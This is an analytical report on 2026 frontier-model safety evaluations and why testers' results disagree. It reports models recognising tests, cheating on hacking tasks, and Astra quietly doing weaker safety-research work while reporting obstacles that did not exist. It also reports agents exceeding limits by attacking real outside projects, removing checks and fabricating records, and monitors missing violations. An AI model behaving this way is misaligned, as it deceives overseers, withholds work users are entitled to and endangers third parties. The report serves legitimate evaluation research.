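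Training may also encourage models to reason about tests without giving them an aim to deceive. Reinforcement learning rewards answers that satisfy a grader, so reasoning about the grader can increase a model's reward. In one example from OpenAI, a model's reasoning referred to both "the evaluation" and "the training environment". In another, the reasoning used "reward", "grade" and "score" somewhat interchangeably. It is hard to tell from such passages whether a model has recognised a safety test or is trying to score well in training.

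OpenAI therefore uses two narrower terms. Metagaming is any reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored. Oversight gaming is acting on this reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result. For instance, a model that avoids a forbidden target because it recognises a trap passes the test without showing that it would respect a real boundary. Another AI model is used to classify runs from their reasoning, but this can't establish that the reasoning caused the behaviour.

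Alarming results can also be hard to interpret when a model suspects it is being tested. AISI gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the rules didn't mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets, such as open-source software projects, in 60 of 499 runs. When the rules more explicitly excluded internet access, it did so in 2 of 500.

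Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If it attacks only targets that it correctly recognises as simulated, the 60 runs are much weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world. But AISI notes that in earlier security incidents, other developers' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before exceeding their limits. A model that attacks only what it believes is simulated could therefore still attack real systems.

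### Cheating on the task

UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as any action outside a task's scope or against its rules that a model takes as a shortcut to its goal, whether or not it intends to deceive. AISI used an AI monitor to review complete records of five models' runs on capture-the-flag hacking tasks. All five models tried to cheat without being prompted to.

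*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports the rates, based on 475 runs per model. The intervals below use the Wilson formula and treat the runs as independent.

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 11.3–17.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 8.8–14.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 9.9–15.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 6.8–12.0% |
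| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | 5.7–10.6% |

The intervals for the three OpenAI models overlap heavily, so the table is weak evidence of any change between them. AISI found no clear relationship between cheating and capability, and thinks the details of each model's training matter a great deal. AISI's monitor can miss cases, so all these rates are lower bounds.

The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems other than the target and probed the test software for answers. AISI had accidentally made one task impossible. The model working on it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

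If that attempt had succeeded, counting it as a solution would have overstated the model's ability on the task. But breaking into the test system would itself have shown hacking skill, and a criminal wouldn't care whether the model had followed a tester's rules. Testers therefore need to record such cheating separately, rather than discard the runs, as evidence about both the model's ability and its conduct.

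Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. The models described their attempts as wrong less than half the time, possibly because they sometimes misunderstood the rules. Their reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. AISI therefore reviews the records by hand before publishing capability results, and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated them. That review takes time, and cheating can still significantly compromise an evaluation, as it did when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol.

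### Astra's weaker work on safety research

Sandbagging is harder to detect than cheating because a deliberate failure can look exactly like a genuine one. Astra could already sandbag undetected when testers told it to.

OpenAI also noticed a related problem in everyday work before it released the model. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's findings, the company first identified it on 20 August. When used for safety research, Astra added unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that didn't exist. One project to evaluate sabotage by AI models made no progress for days, then progressed quickly once the researcher switched to another model.

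OpenAI built pairs of coding tasks with technically identical code to test whether the subject of the work was responsible. Only the names, comments and documentation differed, so that one task in each pair looked like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist when the task looked like safety research and 16% when it looked like capability research. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no difference.

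OpenAI then removed different kinds of runs to see what accounted for the six-point gap. The gap was still 5 points without explicit refusals, and 4.7 without runs in which Astra's reasoning contained a decision to withhold help. It fell to 0.75 only when OpenAI also removed every run with even a brief ethical doubt. Ethical doubts seem closely connected to the weaker work, even where Astra never wrote down a decision to do less.

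OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was hiding its abilities or strategically obstructing safety research, and considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. Consistent with that explanation, instructing Astra to be careful widened the gap by half. The gap also grew from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning. When OpenAI reversed the changes that one earlier training dataset had made to the model, the gap disappeared, but further experiments didn't establish that this dataset alone was the cause.

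thezvi, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, quotes a disagreement over how serious this is. An OpenAI employee known as roon compares it to discomfort with tasks such as training other models to jailbreak, rather than a scheme against alignment. The researcher Neel Nanda replies that an aligned model would tell the user that it didn't want to help. Nanda's point holds even if roon is right about the cause, because researchers who think they have the model's full effort may abandon an approach that works.

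For measuring capability, why Astra made less effort matters less than the fact that it did. Someone who saw only its results on the safety version of these tasks would have underestimated its performance by more than a third. Tests of hacking or biology also involve requests that safety training teaches models to be wary of, so similar caution might lower those scores. Zvi raises this possibility for GPT-6.2 Astra's biology results, but OpenAI hasn't shown that it happens. If a developer used such a model to attack the developer's own safeguards, low effort would make the safeguards look stronger than they are.

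The behaviour also occurred in real use. In 0.25% of the safety tasks and 0.11% of the capability tasks that OpenAI employees requested, Astra's reasoning contained an explicit decision to withhold help without telling the user. These low rates probably miss many cases, because most of the gap in the paired tasks remained even when the reasoning contained no such decision.

### Tests closer to real use

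The obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic, but developers have to keep doing this as models improve. OpenAI notes that an environment that seemed real to one generation of models may be easy for the next to recognise as artificial.

Developers can instead test a new model on real requests rather than invented ones. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, which OpenAI published in June 2026, describes a method that takes recent conversations, removes identifying details, keeps the beginning of each and has the new model continue from there. If the task involves tools, another AI model simulates the tools' responses.

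Before releasing Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' Codex tasks. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's continuations and 34 of Astra's, a fall of 53%. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original records, which came from several models. An AI judge comparing each replay with the original mistook Astra's replay for the original 42.6% of the time, whereas a perfect imitation would score 50%.

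The replay was therefore good but not perfect. OpenAI also compared the models on only the tasks where neither had written that it suspected a test. Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol on those tasks, so stated suspicion doesn't explain its better result.

Outside testers rarely have access to a company's records. OpenAI tested a substitute by replaying about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, with five of its models. Older conversations may miss current problems because people now use AI differently.

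Researchers can observe models in real use instead of trying to imitate it. OpenAI monitors its models during training and when employees use them. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a similar study from outside the developers, examined 8,600 real coding agent sessions and found that the agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. But monitors miss some misbehaviour, and safeguards that block an action also hide what the model would have done next. OpenAI's employees also work differently from typical customers, and it is difficult to compare models when the users and tasks keep changing.

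Replay and observation can also both miss rare failures. None of Astra's 54,218 replayed tasks received the highest severity rating, which OpenAI reserves for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. The true rate could still be as high as one in 18,000. At that rate, a million tasks a day would produce about 55 cases.

OpenAI looks for rare failures by giving AI auditors large amounts of computing power to search for conditions in which a model misbehaves. The auditors have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating replacement records. Their findings show which failures are possible but not how common they are, because the auditors keep changing the conditions until something goes wrong.

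OpenAI combines all these methods because each has different weaknesses. The combination is less reassuring if several methods depend on the same monitors. In the UK AISI report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

Weaker monitoring also makes a clean record harder to interpret. After examining GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) warned that it could become more concerned if later models displayed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because those models may have learned to avoid detection. As a partial check, OpenAI now tests whether the monitors still catch the failures that auditors provoke.

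## Why do different testers report different results for the same model?

By the time OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, its own staff and several outside groups had tested the model for dangerous abilities. They came to different conclusions about how much it had improved on GPT-6 Astra.

In biology, OpenAI's tests showed almost no change. Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements, according to thezvi's account of the system card. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, found that the model was better in some respects and worse in others, and two specialists judged it weak at devising biological threats. In hacking, AISI placed the model at the frontier, but Irregular found no improvement.

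### What could explain the GPT-6.2 Astra results

The hacking results are compatible because a model can be "at the frontier" compared with all its rivals and still show "no improvement" over its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which was already at the frontier. Both models also succeeded in every completed run on AISI's Zero Energy range, so success rates couldn't show an improvement. It could only appear in time and cost, which both fell sharply.

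Irregular's tests on real products left more room for improvement, because GPT-6 Astra had failed most of the harder challenges. The newer model may therefore have become more efficient at attacks its predecessor could already carry out, without gaining the ability to carry out harder ones. OpenAI's browser tests complicate this explanation, since the success rate rose from 31.5% to 53.5%. But they cover only one kind of target, and a gain on browsers could easily go unnoticed in a broader set of challenges.

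The biology results are harder to reconcile. thezvi's best guess is that the model detected it was being evaluated and underperformed, deliberately or not. But if it had underperformed on every biology test, Sequitur would have seen weak results too. This explanation works only if Sequitur's tasks looked less like a test of dangerous biology than OpenAI's did.

Another, more ordinary explanation is that the model may have improved at practical science but not at the knowledge that many risk tests measure. OpenAI reports that the model scored 9 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of scientific work at a computer, and set a new high on another test that includes interpreting real biological data.

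Before releasing the model, OpenAI changed which high-risk requests it refuses, so refusals could also have hidden a gain in ability. If some groups tested an earlier version, or corrected for refusals when others didn't, the groups would have reported different scores for the same underlying ability.

Chance alone may explain SecureBio's mixed result. If a model's ability hasn't changed and its score on each of four tests is equally likely to rise or fall by chance, all four scores will move in the same direction only one time in eight. The results will be mixed the rest of the time.

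OpenAI could tell these explanations apart with the method it used for Astra's weaker work on safety research. It would give both models pairs of biology tasks that require the same steps but involve different organisms, one harmless and one dangerous. If the newer model did better only on the harmless versions, refusals or caution would be hiding a real gain. If it did better on Sequitur's kind of task in both versions, the choice of tasks would be the better explanation.

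OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists the Sequitur and SecureBio results under "additional informational assessments", separately from the tests OpenAI uses to assess the High and Critical levels. OpenAI's own nearly flat results therefore seem to have had more formal weight in its decision than Sequitur's large gains.

### The version, and what it refuses

In October 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development that has exactly the same weights as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI changed only what the model would answer and who could use it. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) gives both versions' results on a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk:

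| Version | Questions refused | Score if refusals don't count as correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% | 63.3% |
| GPT-Rosalind-6 | 9.4% | 78.3% |

The scores differ by 15 points, although the underlying model is the same. Dividing each score by the share of questions answered gives roughly 89% for Astra and 86% for Rosalind, so refusals account for almost all of the difference.

OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as correct, because safety training may hide some of what a model knows. Rosalind scores 85.0% by this rule, above OpenAI's indicative threshold of 80% for High on this test, but it falls below the threshold when refusals count as wrong. Counting refusals as correct probably overstates what the model knows, since it would have got some of those questions wrong. But counting them as wrong treats every refusal as a lack of knowledge, which is a worse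 mistake in a test of dangerous ability.

Testers can use "safeguards off" to describe different versions of the same model. From 2 to 9 April 2026, SecureBio tested two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biological content filter disabled. Disabling a filter doesn't remove the refusals a model learned in training. Another group could test a version without those refusals, also call it "safeguards off", and report a higher score.

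### Harness, tools and budget

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules and goal of unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same day.

Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* attributes the difference in results to the harness. The standard harness deletes the model's reasoning after every move, so the model may have to work out again what it had already learned. Testers use this harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms. The other harness, a "provider adapter", lets Astra keep its reasoning from one move to the next.

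Both scores are valid. The lower one is better for comparing Astra with a competitor's model under the same conditions, while the higher one is better for judging what someone could do with Astra, because a real user would have no reason to delete its reasoning. A test of dangerous ability should therefore use the best harness a serious attacker could obtain, even if that makes comparisons between companies less fair.

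A harness can reverse the apparent order of two model generations. On SWE-bench, a public test of software engineering, AISI compared models in a minimal harness with the best agents from outside developers. The difference was largest in late 2024, when the better harnesses raised the average success rate by almost 40%. Historically, the newest model in a minimal harness did not match the best agent built on the previous generation. Two groups could therefore disagree about which of two models was more capable because one group had a better harness.

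The difference shrank in AISI's more recent results. AISI wasn't sure whether newer models needed less help, the test had become too easy, or developers hadn't yet built good harnesses for them.

The budget for each run can also create a difference between two models or hide one. Suppose a tester had stopped every Zero Energy run at $200. GPT-6.2 Astra, whose median successful run cost $168, would still have succeeded at least half the time, but GPT-6 Astra, whose median was $429, would have failed more than half the time. This tester would have reported a large improvement in success rate, whereas AISI, which allowed longer runs, reported a tie.

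Small differences in tools matter when scores are close. On the day it released Rosalind, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's score on SecureBio's World Class Bio test from 61.6% to 59.2%, Infobae reports. The original run had used web search, while the runs for the comparison models had not. An error of 2.4 points wouldn't affect a judgment about large gains, but it could make a slight decline look like a slight improvement.

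Outside testers have to decide how much of a developer's advice to follow when they set up a model. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI suggested ways to draw out the model's full ability, but SecureBio kept control of its own methods. A tester who ignores such advice may underestimate the model, but if every tester follows it, they may all miss abilities that the developer also missed.

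### What counts as a success

METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol show how much a scoring rule can matter. The model cheated on some tasks, and METR estimated its 50% time horizon at 11.3 hours when it counted those runs as failures, 71 hours when it left them out, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

Because of one decision about scoring, the highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. If horizons double every four months, that difference equals about a year and a half of progress.

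Reclassifying a modest share of runs can change the horizon this much because the success curve is fairly flat. If GPT-5.6 Sol's curve has the same slope as Claude Opus 4.5's, then in METR's formula a horizon of 11.3 hours corresponds to a 45% success rate on tasks that take a person 16 hours. A horizon of 71 hours corresponds to 70%, and one of 270 hours to 84%. Reclassifying a quarter of the runs on those tasks from failures to successes would therefore multiply the horizon by about six.

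None of the rules is right for every purpose. An employer who wants to know how much honest work a model can do should count cheating as failure. In a hacking test, a shortcut through the test software may demonstrate the ability being measured. Leaving out the cheating runs can bias the result if models cheat most on tasks they can't otherwise solve, because the remaining runs would then be on easier tasks, on average.

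Testers also have to decide how to combine repeated attempts. In the biology test above, OpenAI took the model's most frequent answer from 32 attempts. If a question has only two possible answers and the model is right 60% of the time, the most frequent answer will be right about 87% of the time. If the model is right 40% of the time, the most frequent answer will be right about 13% of the time. Taking the most frequent answer therefore exaggerates the difference between questions the model usually gets right and those it usually gets wrong.

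Another tester might count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. Given 32 attempts, a model with a 5% chance per attempt would then solve the task 81% of the time, but almost never under the majority rule. The any-attempt rule suits hacking, because an attacker may be able to see which attempt worked. It suits laboratory protocols less well, because a novice with 32 different protocols might not know which one to follow.

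The grader introduces errors of its own. If s is the share of real successes a grader recognises and f is the share of failures it wrongly accepts, the measured and true success rates have this relationship:

measured rate = s × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

FAR.AI's automated judge recognizes 76% of successful jailbreak attempts (s = 0.76) and wrongly counts 2.3% of failed ones as successes (f = 0.023). It would therefore give a jailbreak that really worked on 80% of requests a score of 61%, while human graders who made no mistakes would give it 80%. If both testing groups publish their graders' error rates, readers can calculate the true rate from each reported score and compare those rates instead.

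### Which tasks, and compared with whom

OpenAI and AISI found opposite trends when they tested whether GPT-6 Astra stays within its authorised limits. In the test OpenAI built after the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, while Astra never did.

AISI tested whether the models would attack outside parties during a simulated hacking task. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, Astra completed a software supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. Astra sometimes created fake identities and tried to get malicious code into open-source projects. Its reasoning often identified the task's limits before Astra exceeded them.

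OpenAI's test alone would suggest that Astra respects limits far better than Sol, and AISI's alone would suggest the reverse. Astra may have learned to avoid the kind of violation that happened at Hugging Face without learning to avoid others. AISI's figures count completed attacks, so Sol's rate may also have been lower because it was less able to finish a supply-chain attack. The instructions mattered too, since Astra's attack rate fell substantially when AISI told it that anything not specifically listed was off limits.

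OpenAI added a caution to the GPT-6 Astra system card six days after release that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. AISI's result illustrates why. One test in which a model often behaves unacceptably is enough to show that it can, no matter how many other tests it passes.

OpenAI's own figures for Sol also vary. Shortly before Astra's release, OpenAI put Sol's rate at 56% on what appears to be the same test. The eight-point difference is small compared with the gap between Sol's rate and Astra's zero, but it gives some idea of how much results can vary even when the same company tests the same model.

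The results of capability tests depend on which tasks the testers choose. In AISI's 2025 trends report, the best models were up to 90% better than human experts at helping people fix problems with laboratory experiments, but they struggled to design a complete plasmid. Both tests were in the same field, yet testers who ran only the first would have reached a very different view of the models from testers who ran only the second.

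Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes three purposes that lead developers to choose different tasks. They may compare a new model with an older one they have already judged safe. They may test whether the model removes a particular obstacle, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skill. Or they may simulate a large part of an attack and measure how much the model helps. A model could beat its predecessor on general biology questions without removing the most important obstacle, so testers doing the first kind of assessment could report a large gain while those doing the second report little added danger.

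How impressive a model looks also depends on which people testers compare it with. AISI compares scores with the average of its specialists, which was 38% in biology. SecureBio reports that GPT-5.5 outscored every human expert on its knowledge tests, which is a stronger result than beating the average. If the best specialist in AISI's group scored 65%, a model that scored 61% would be far above the average specialist but below the best one, so whether it was "better than experts" would depend on the comparison.

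### Why jailbreak times differ even more

Capability testers usually run a fixed set of tasks. But the time it takes to jailbreak a model depends on the testers as well as the model, so two groups can report very different times for identical safeguards.

Testers reported different results for GPT-5.5. AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for its hacking safeguards in six hours. Timm and colleagues ran FAR.AI's 1,500 prepared attacks on four current models and found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in any of five fields, including hacking.

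The difference in method is probably enough to explain these results. AISI's experts could learn from the model's responses, while FAR.AI set its attacks in advance. But AISI also attacked a near-final version before release, and OpenAI then changed the safeguards. FAR.AI's result is equally compatible with OpenAI having fixed the weakness and with the weakness still being there but prepared attacks being unable to exploit it.

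A tester's skill makes a large difference to results even with the same materials, as FAR.AI's expert-chosen combinations showed, but it affects rankings much less. Across ten pairings of model and field for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the expert's success rates and those of the random search had a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean identical rankings. One team's ranking of safeguards is therefore more likely to hold for another team than its exact success rates or hours are.

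Prior knowledge can greatly shorten the work. In AISI's comparison of two biology systems, the 10-minute result used an attack that was already public. A team that has spent months on one company's safeguards also starts with ideas that a new team would have to develop, and its hours on the latest model don't include that earlier work.

Access affects results because testers may be exempt from the account bans that would interrupt an attacker, or may have a version with some safeguards removed. This makes the safeguards look weaker than they are in public use. But testers usually have a deadline, while an attacker can continue for months. A report that a team found no jailbreak should give the hours it worked, because failure after six hours is much weaker evidence that the safeguards hold than failure after 600.

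### When two developers test each other's models

In mid-2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some external safeguards relaxed, and published the results that August. Each company could run the same tests on its own models and the other's, which removed one common reason for disagreement but not the others. OpenAI cautioned that the comparison was not exactly like for like, because the companies had different access to the models and each knew its own much better.

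Results still depended heavily on how testers scored refusals. On OpenAI's tests of whether models make up facts, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions. OpenAI's models refused far less often but gave more false answers.

Suppose one model answers 20 out of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and refuses 70, while another answers 50 correctly, gets 40 wrong and refuses 10. A tester who counts wrong answers will rate the first model much better, and one who counts correct answers will rate it much worse. A customer who wants a quick draft might prefer the second model, but one who can't check the answers should prefer the first.

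An exchange like this is also useful because a company may have trained its models, deliberately or not, to do well on its own tests. A competitor's tests are less likely to have this problem. But a competitor may set up an unfamiliar model badly, and it has little reason to spend weeks fixing the setup. Even a fair exchange therefore doesn't replace testing by people who don't sell models.

### How to read two conflicting reports

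It makes sense to check first for differences that can change a result most, and leave small statistical effects until later.

1. **Check that the reports measure the same thing.** One may describe how capable a model is and the other how much it has improved. For safeguards, one may cover the model's refusals and the other the whole system with its filters.
2. **Compare the rules for success.** Find out how each tester counted refusals, cheating and repeated attempts. If one report gives results under several rules, use the rule that matches the other report.
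3. **Compare the versions.** Look for the date or name of the checkpoint, which safeguards were on, and whether the developer changed anything afterwards.
4. **Compare harnesses, tools and budgets.** For safeguards, compare the testers' experience, hours and access instead.
5. **Look at the tasks.** If a model solved nearly everything or nearly nothing, the test can't show a difference between it and a similar model. Check whether the tasks resemble the harm in question and who provided the human baseline.
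6. **Check the grader and the number of runs.** If the confidence intervals overlap a great deal, there may be no disagreement to explain.

Reports often leave out details a reader needs for these checks. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports with a standard for describing chemical and biological tests. Across the reports, examples of test material and detailed lists of elicitation conditions were among the less thoroughly reported items. Developers have good reasons to keep some biology questions secret, but publishing a token budget or a description of the tools would rarely help anyone build a weapon.

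### When to believe the more worrying figure

If the checks don't explain the disagreement, the higher figure is usually more credible for dangerous capability, and the lower one for safeguards. A capability score is only a minimum, because the model may be able to do more than the test showed. One working jailbreak proves that the safeguards can be beaten, while a failed search may only mean that the searchers weren't good enough.

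This reasoning applies only to valid successes. A reader should set aside the higher capability figure if the model had already seen the answers, the grader accepted wrong ones, or the model took a shortcut that wouldn't exist outside the test. The lower safeguard figure may be out of date if the developer has since fixed the weakness and the same testers have failed to find another. A developer's statement that it has fixed the problem is weaker evidence than such a retest.

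Always believing the most worrying tester also produces false alarms, and these become more common as more groups test a model. Suppose five groups each decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Each has a 10% chance of a false alarm if it hasn't, and a 40% chance of missing it if it has. If their errors are independent, the two obvious rules give these results:

| Rule | False alarm if the model is below the threshold | Miss if it is above |
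|---|---|---|
| Act if any group raises the alarm | 41% | 1% |
| Act if at least three groups do | 0.9% | 32% |

If there is also a 20% chance that the model has crossed the threshold, acting on any alarm is the better rule when a miss does more than about five times as much damage as a false alarm. Missing an ability to cause a pandemic would clearly do that much damage, but missing an ability to write slightly better phishing emails might not.

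Real testers often use similar tasks and receive the same version of the model from the developer, so their errors aren't independent. Five reports may then provide little more evidence than two independent ones. False alarms are therefore less frequent than the table suggests, but every group is more likely to miss the same danger.

False alarms also harm people. GPT-6 Astra's refusals block some biologists with legitimate questions, and only organisations that OpenAI approves can use Rosalind instead. The US government's shutdown of Claude Fable 5 also affected many people who had nothing to do with hacking. Responses to an unconfirmed result should therefore be easy to reverse. For example, a developer could delay wider access for two weeks and pay both groups of testers to repeat the test on the same version with the same harness before it imposes permanent restrictions.

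A sensible precaution would be to run Sequitur's tasks and OpenAI's on the same version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with refusals removed, before OpenAI relaxes any biological safeguards or relies on its own flat results to approve a successor. Taking Sequitur's result seriously doesn't require declaring the model Critical in biology.

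## Can outside testers keep up with development?

Only the developer can supply the same version of a model for two disputed tests. Outside testers rely on developers for almost everything: time before release, the configuration customers will get, a version with the safeguards off, the model's full reasoning, enough computing power and permission to publish. In 2026 they often had enough of these to find a serious problem, but seldom enough to conclude that a model had none. For example, AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. Apollo gave little weight to GPT-6 Astra's good behaviour, partly because it had only three days to test the model.

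### Days instead of weeks

In July 2026, some testers reported getting far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* adds that testers often have to share one connection to the model, with a cap on its use. They therefore can't easily make up for the lost time by running more tests at once.

On AISI's Zero Energy range, a hard test, GPT-6 Astra's median successful run lasted 42.6 hours. Twelve runs of that length would take about three weeks if done one after another. A tester with only three days would have to do all twelve in parallel, because even two in a row would take 85 hours.

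The runs are fairly cheap, since twelve runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 come to about $2,000. Building the range took more resources, as AISI spent five months on it.

To always have an unsolved range ready, a tester needs as many teams as the time it takes to build a range divided by the time the range stays unsolved. If a range takes five months to build, one team can keep up when each range lasts five months, but the tester needs five teams when each lasts only one month. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*, AISI plans to run Zero Energy on other companies' models. AISI can get more use out of the range this way, but it won't help measure the next OpenAI model.

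Tests on real software can cost much more. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder hacking test, in which models would have to exploit serious unpublished flaws. To build it responsibly, he would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty flaws, the number in the set OpenAI built for Astra, would cost $1–2 million before the first run. One AI company suggested having its model look for new flaws on the open internet instead.

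Smaller computing budgets would save money, but AISI warned in July that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). The institute has also released software that stops a test once the result is precise enough and keeps testing where the result is still uncertain. For instance, if a model has succeeded at a task in all twelve runs, a tester would learn more by spending the next $168 on a task the model sometimes fails.

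### The right version, and its reasoning

AISI has unusually good access to models with safeguards turned off, because developers let it disable their hacking filters. The final configuration is harder to get, since developers may change safeguards until just before release. With GPT-5.5, AISI received a faulty configuration and couldn't check OpenAI's fixes.

Researchers without such arrangements have to work with public models and may worry about legal action if they try to break the models' safeguards. At a 2024 workshop described in Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024), many speakers wanted "safe harbors", legal and technical protections for outside evaluators. Software security already encourages outside testing with legal protections and bug bounties.

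Testers also need to read a model's reasoning, but long agent runs produce so much of it that testers use other AI models to help. For a time, OpenAI asked AISI to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models. AISI objected that this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare, Exame reports.

In one AISI test, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of simulated tasks in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. The newer model missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the older model's actions. It missed 51% when it also saw the older model's full reasoning, perhaps because the reasoning contained plausible excuses for the violations.

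AISI warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. It could check whether they did in this case by giving the same records to another company's model, but OpenAI's restriction ruled out that comparison while it was in force. The risk of distillation is a plausible reason for OpenAI to be careful. AISI could address that concern by running an open-weight model on its own computers, so that the reasoning never reached a competitor.

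### Who decides what testers can publish

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in September 2026 that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. Yet as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*.

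The companies dispute parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has already worked with control their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI denies that it seeks to approve full reports. It removes confidential information, and evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

Both companies fear that evaluators could carry trade secrets to a competitor. This fear is reasonable, especially when evaluators see how a model is trained. But the information a company most wants to protect can also be what a reader needs to judge the risk. For example, a new training method might explain both why a model is better than its rivals and why it has become harder to monitor.

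Control over publication matters even if every published report is honest. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and that an evaluator raises an alarm for 60% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. A favourable report, meaning one without an alarm, then lowers the chance of danger to 10%. If the company hires three independent evaluators and publishes only one favourable report, the chance falls only to 16%, because even a dangerous model would get at least one favourable report 78% of the time.

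Companies could largely solve this by announcing each evaluation before it starts, so readers would notice if a report were missing. OpenAI has proposed that companies and assessors agree on scope and access before testing, but readers would also need to know about the agreement.

### A model that Britain couldn't test

Governments can also restrict access. On 12 June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for all users. Two weeks later, the government let more than 100 approved US organisations use Mythos 5 again, but kept the licensing restrictions for everyone else (Reuters, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations*, 2026).

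AISI did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before Anthropic launched it on 1 September. This was the first time AISI had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic told AISI that no organisation outside the US had access.

Some British officials suspected that the US government had asked Anthropic to leave AISI out, but this is unconfirmed, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which relays reporting by the *Financial Times*. Anthropic said at the time that it was working with the US government to give more partners access, including some abroad.

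AISI still had access to other companies' models. It tested GPT-6 Astra before its release that same week, and Britain's AI minister later confirmed that it was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. By then, the White House had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. The Indian Express reports that the minister was confident testing would continue, but told reporters that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

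US government testing only partly makes up for a loss of access abroad. CAISI's evaluations are voluntary too, and when the administration announced them, Cybersecurity Dive reported that it was unclear what standards the agency would use. A second government's tests are also valuable because its experts may try something the first group didn't. Missing Mythos 5.1 was particularly unfortunate for AISI because the institute had just discovered the model's predecessor attacking real targets.

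### When a test harms people outside it

That discovery began on 28 July, when AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. The institute was comparing two cyber ranges in 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents had acted against real people and organisations without authorisation. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

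The agents hadn't escaped, since AISI had given them internet access to download tools. It had also switched off the developers' hacking filters and hadn't specifically told the agents to leave outside targets alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without exceeding its limits. But agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

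Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs included unauthorised actions, compared with one of Sol's 35. The runs weren't independent, so the resulting rates of 21% and 3% aren't reliable. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts on the internet, and later agents found and used them. Open internet access can therefore distort a test's statistics as well as endanger outsiders.

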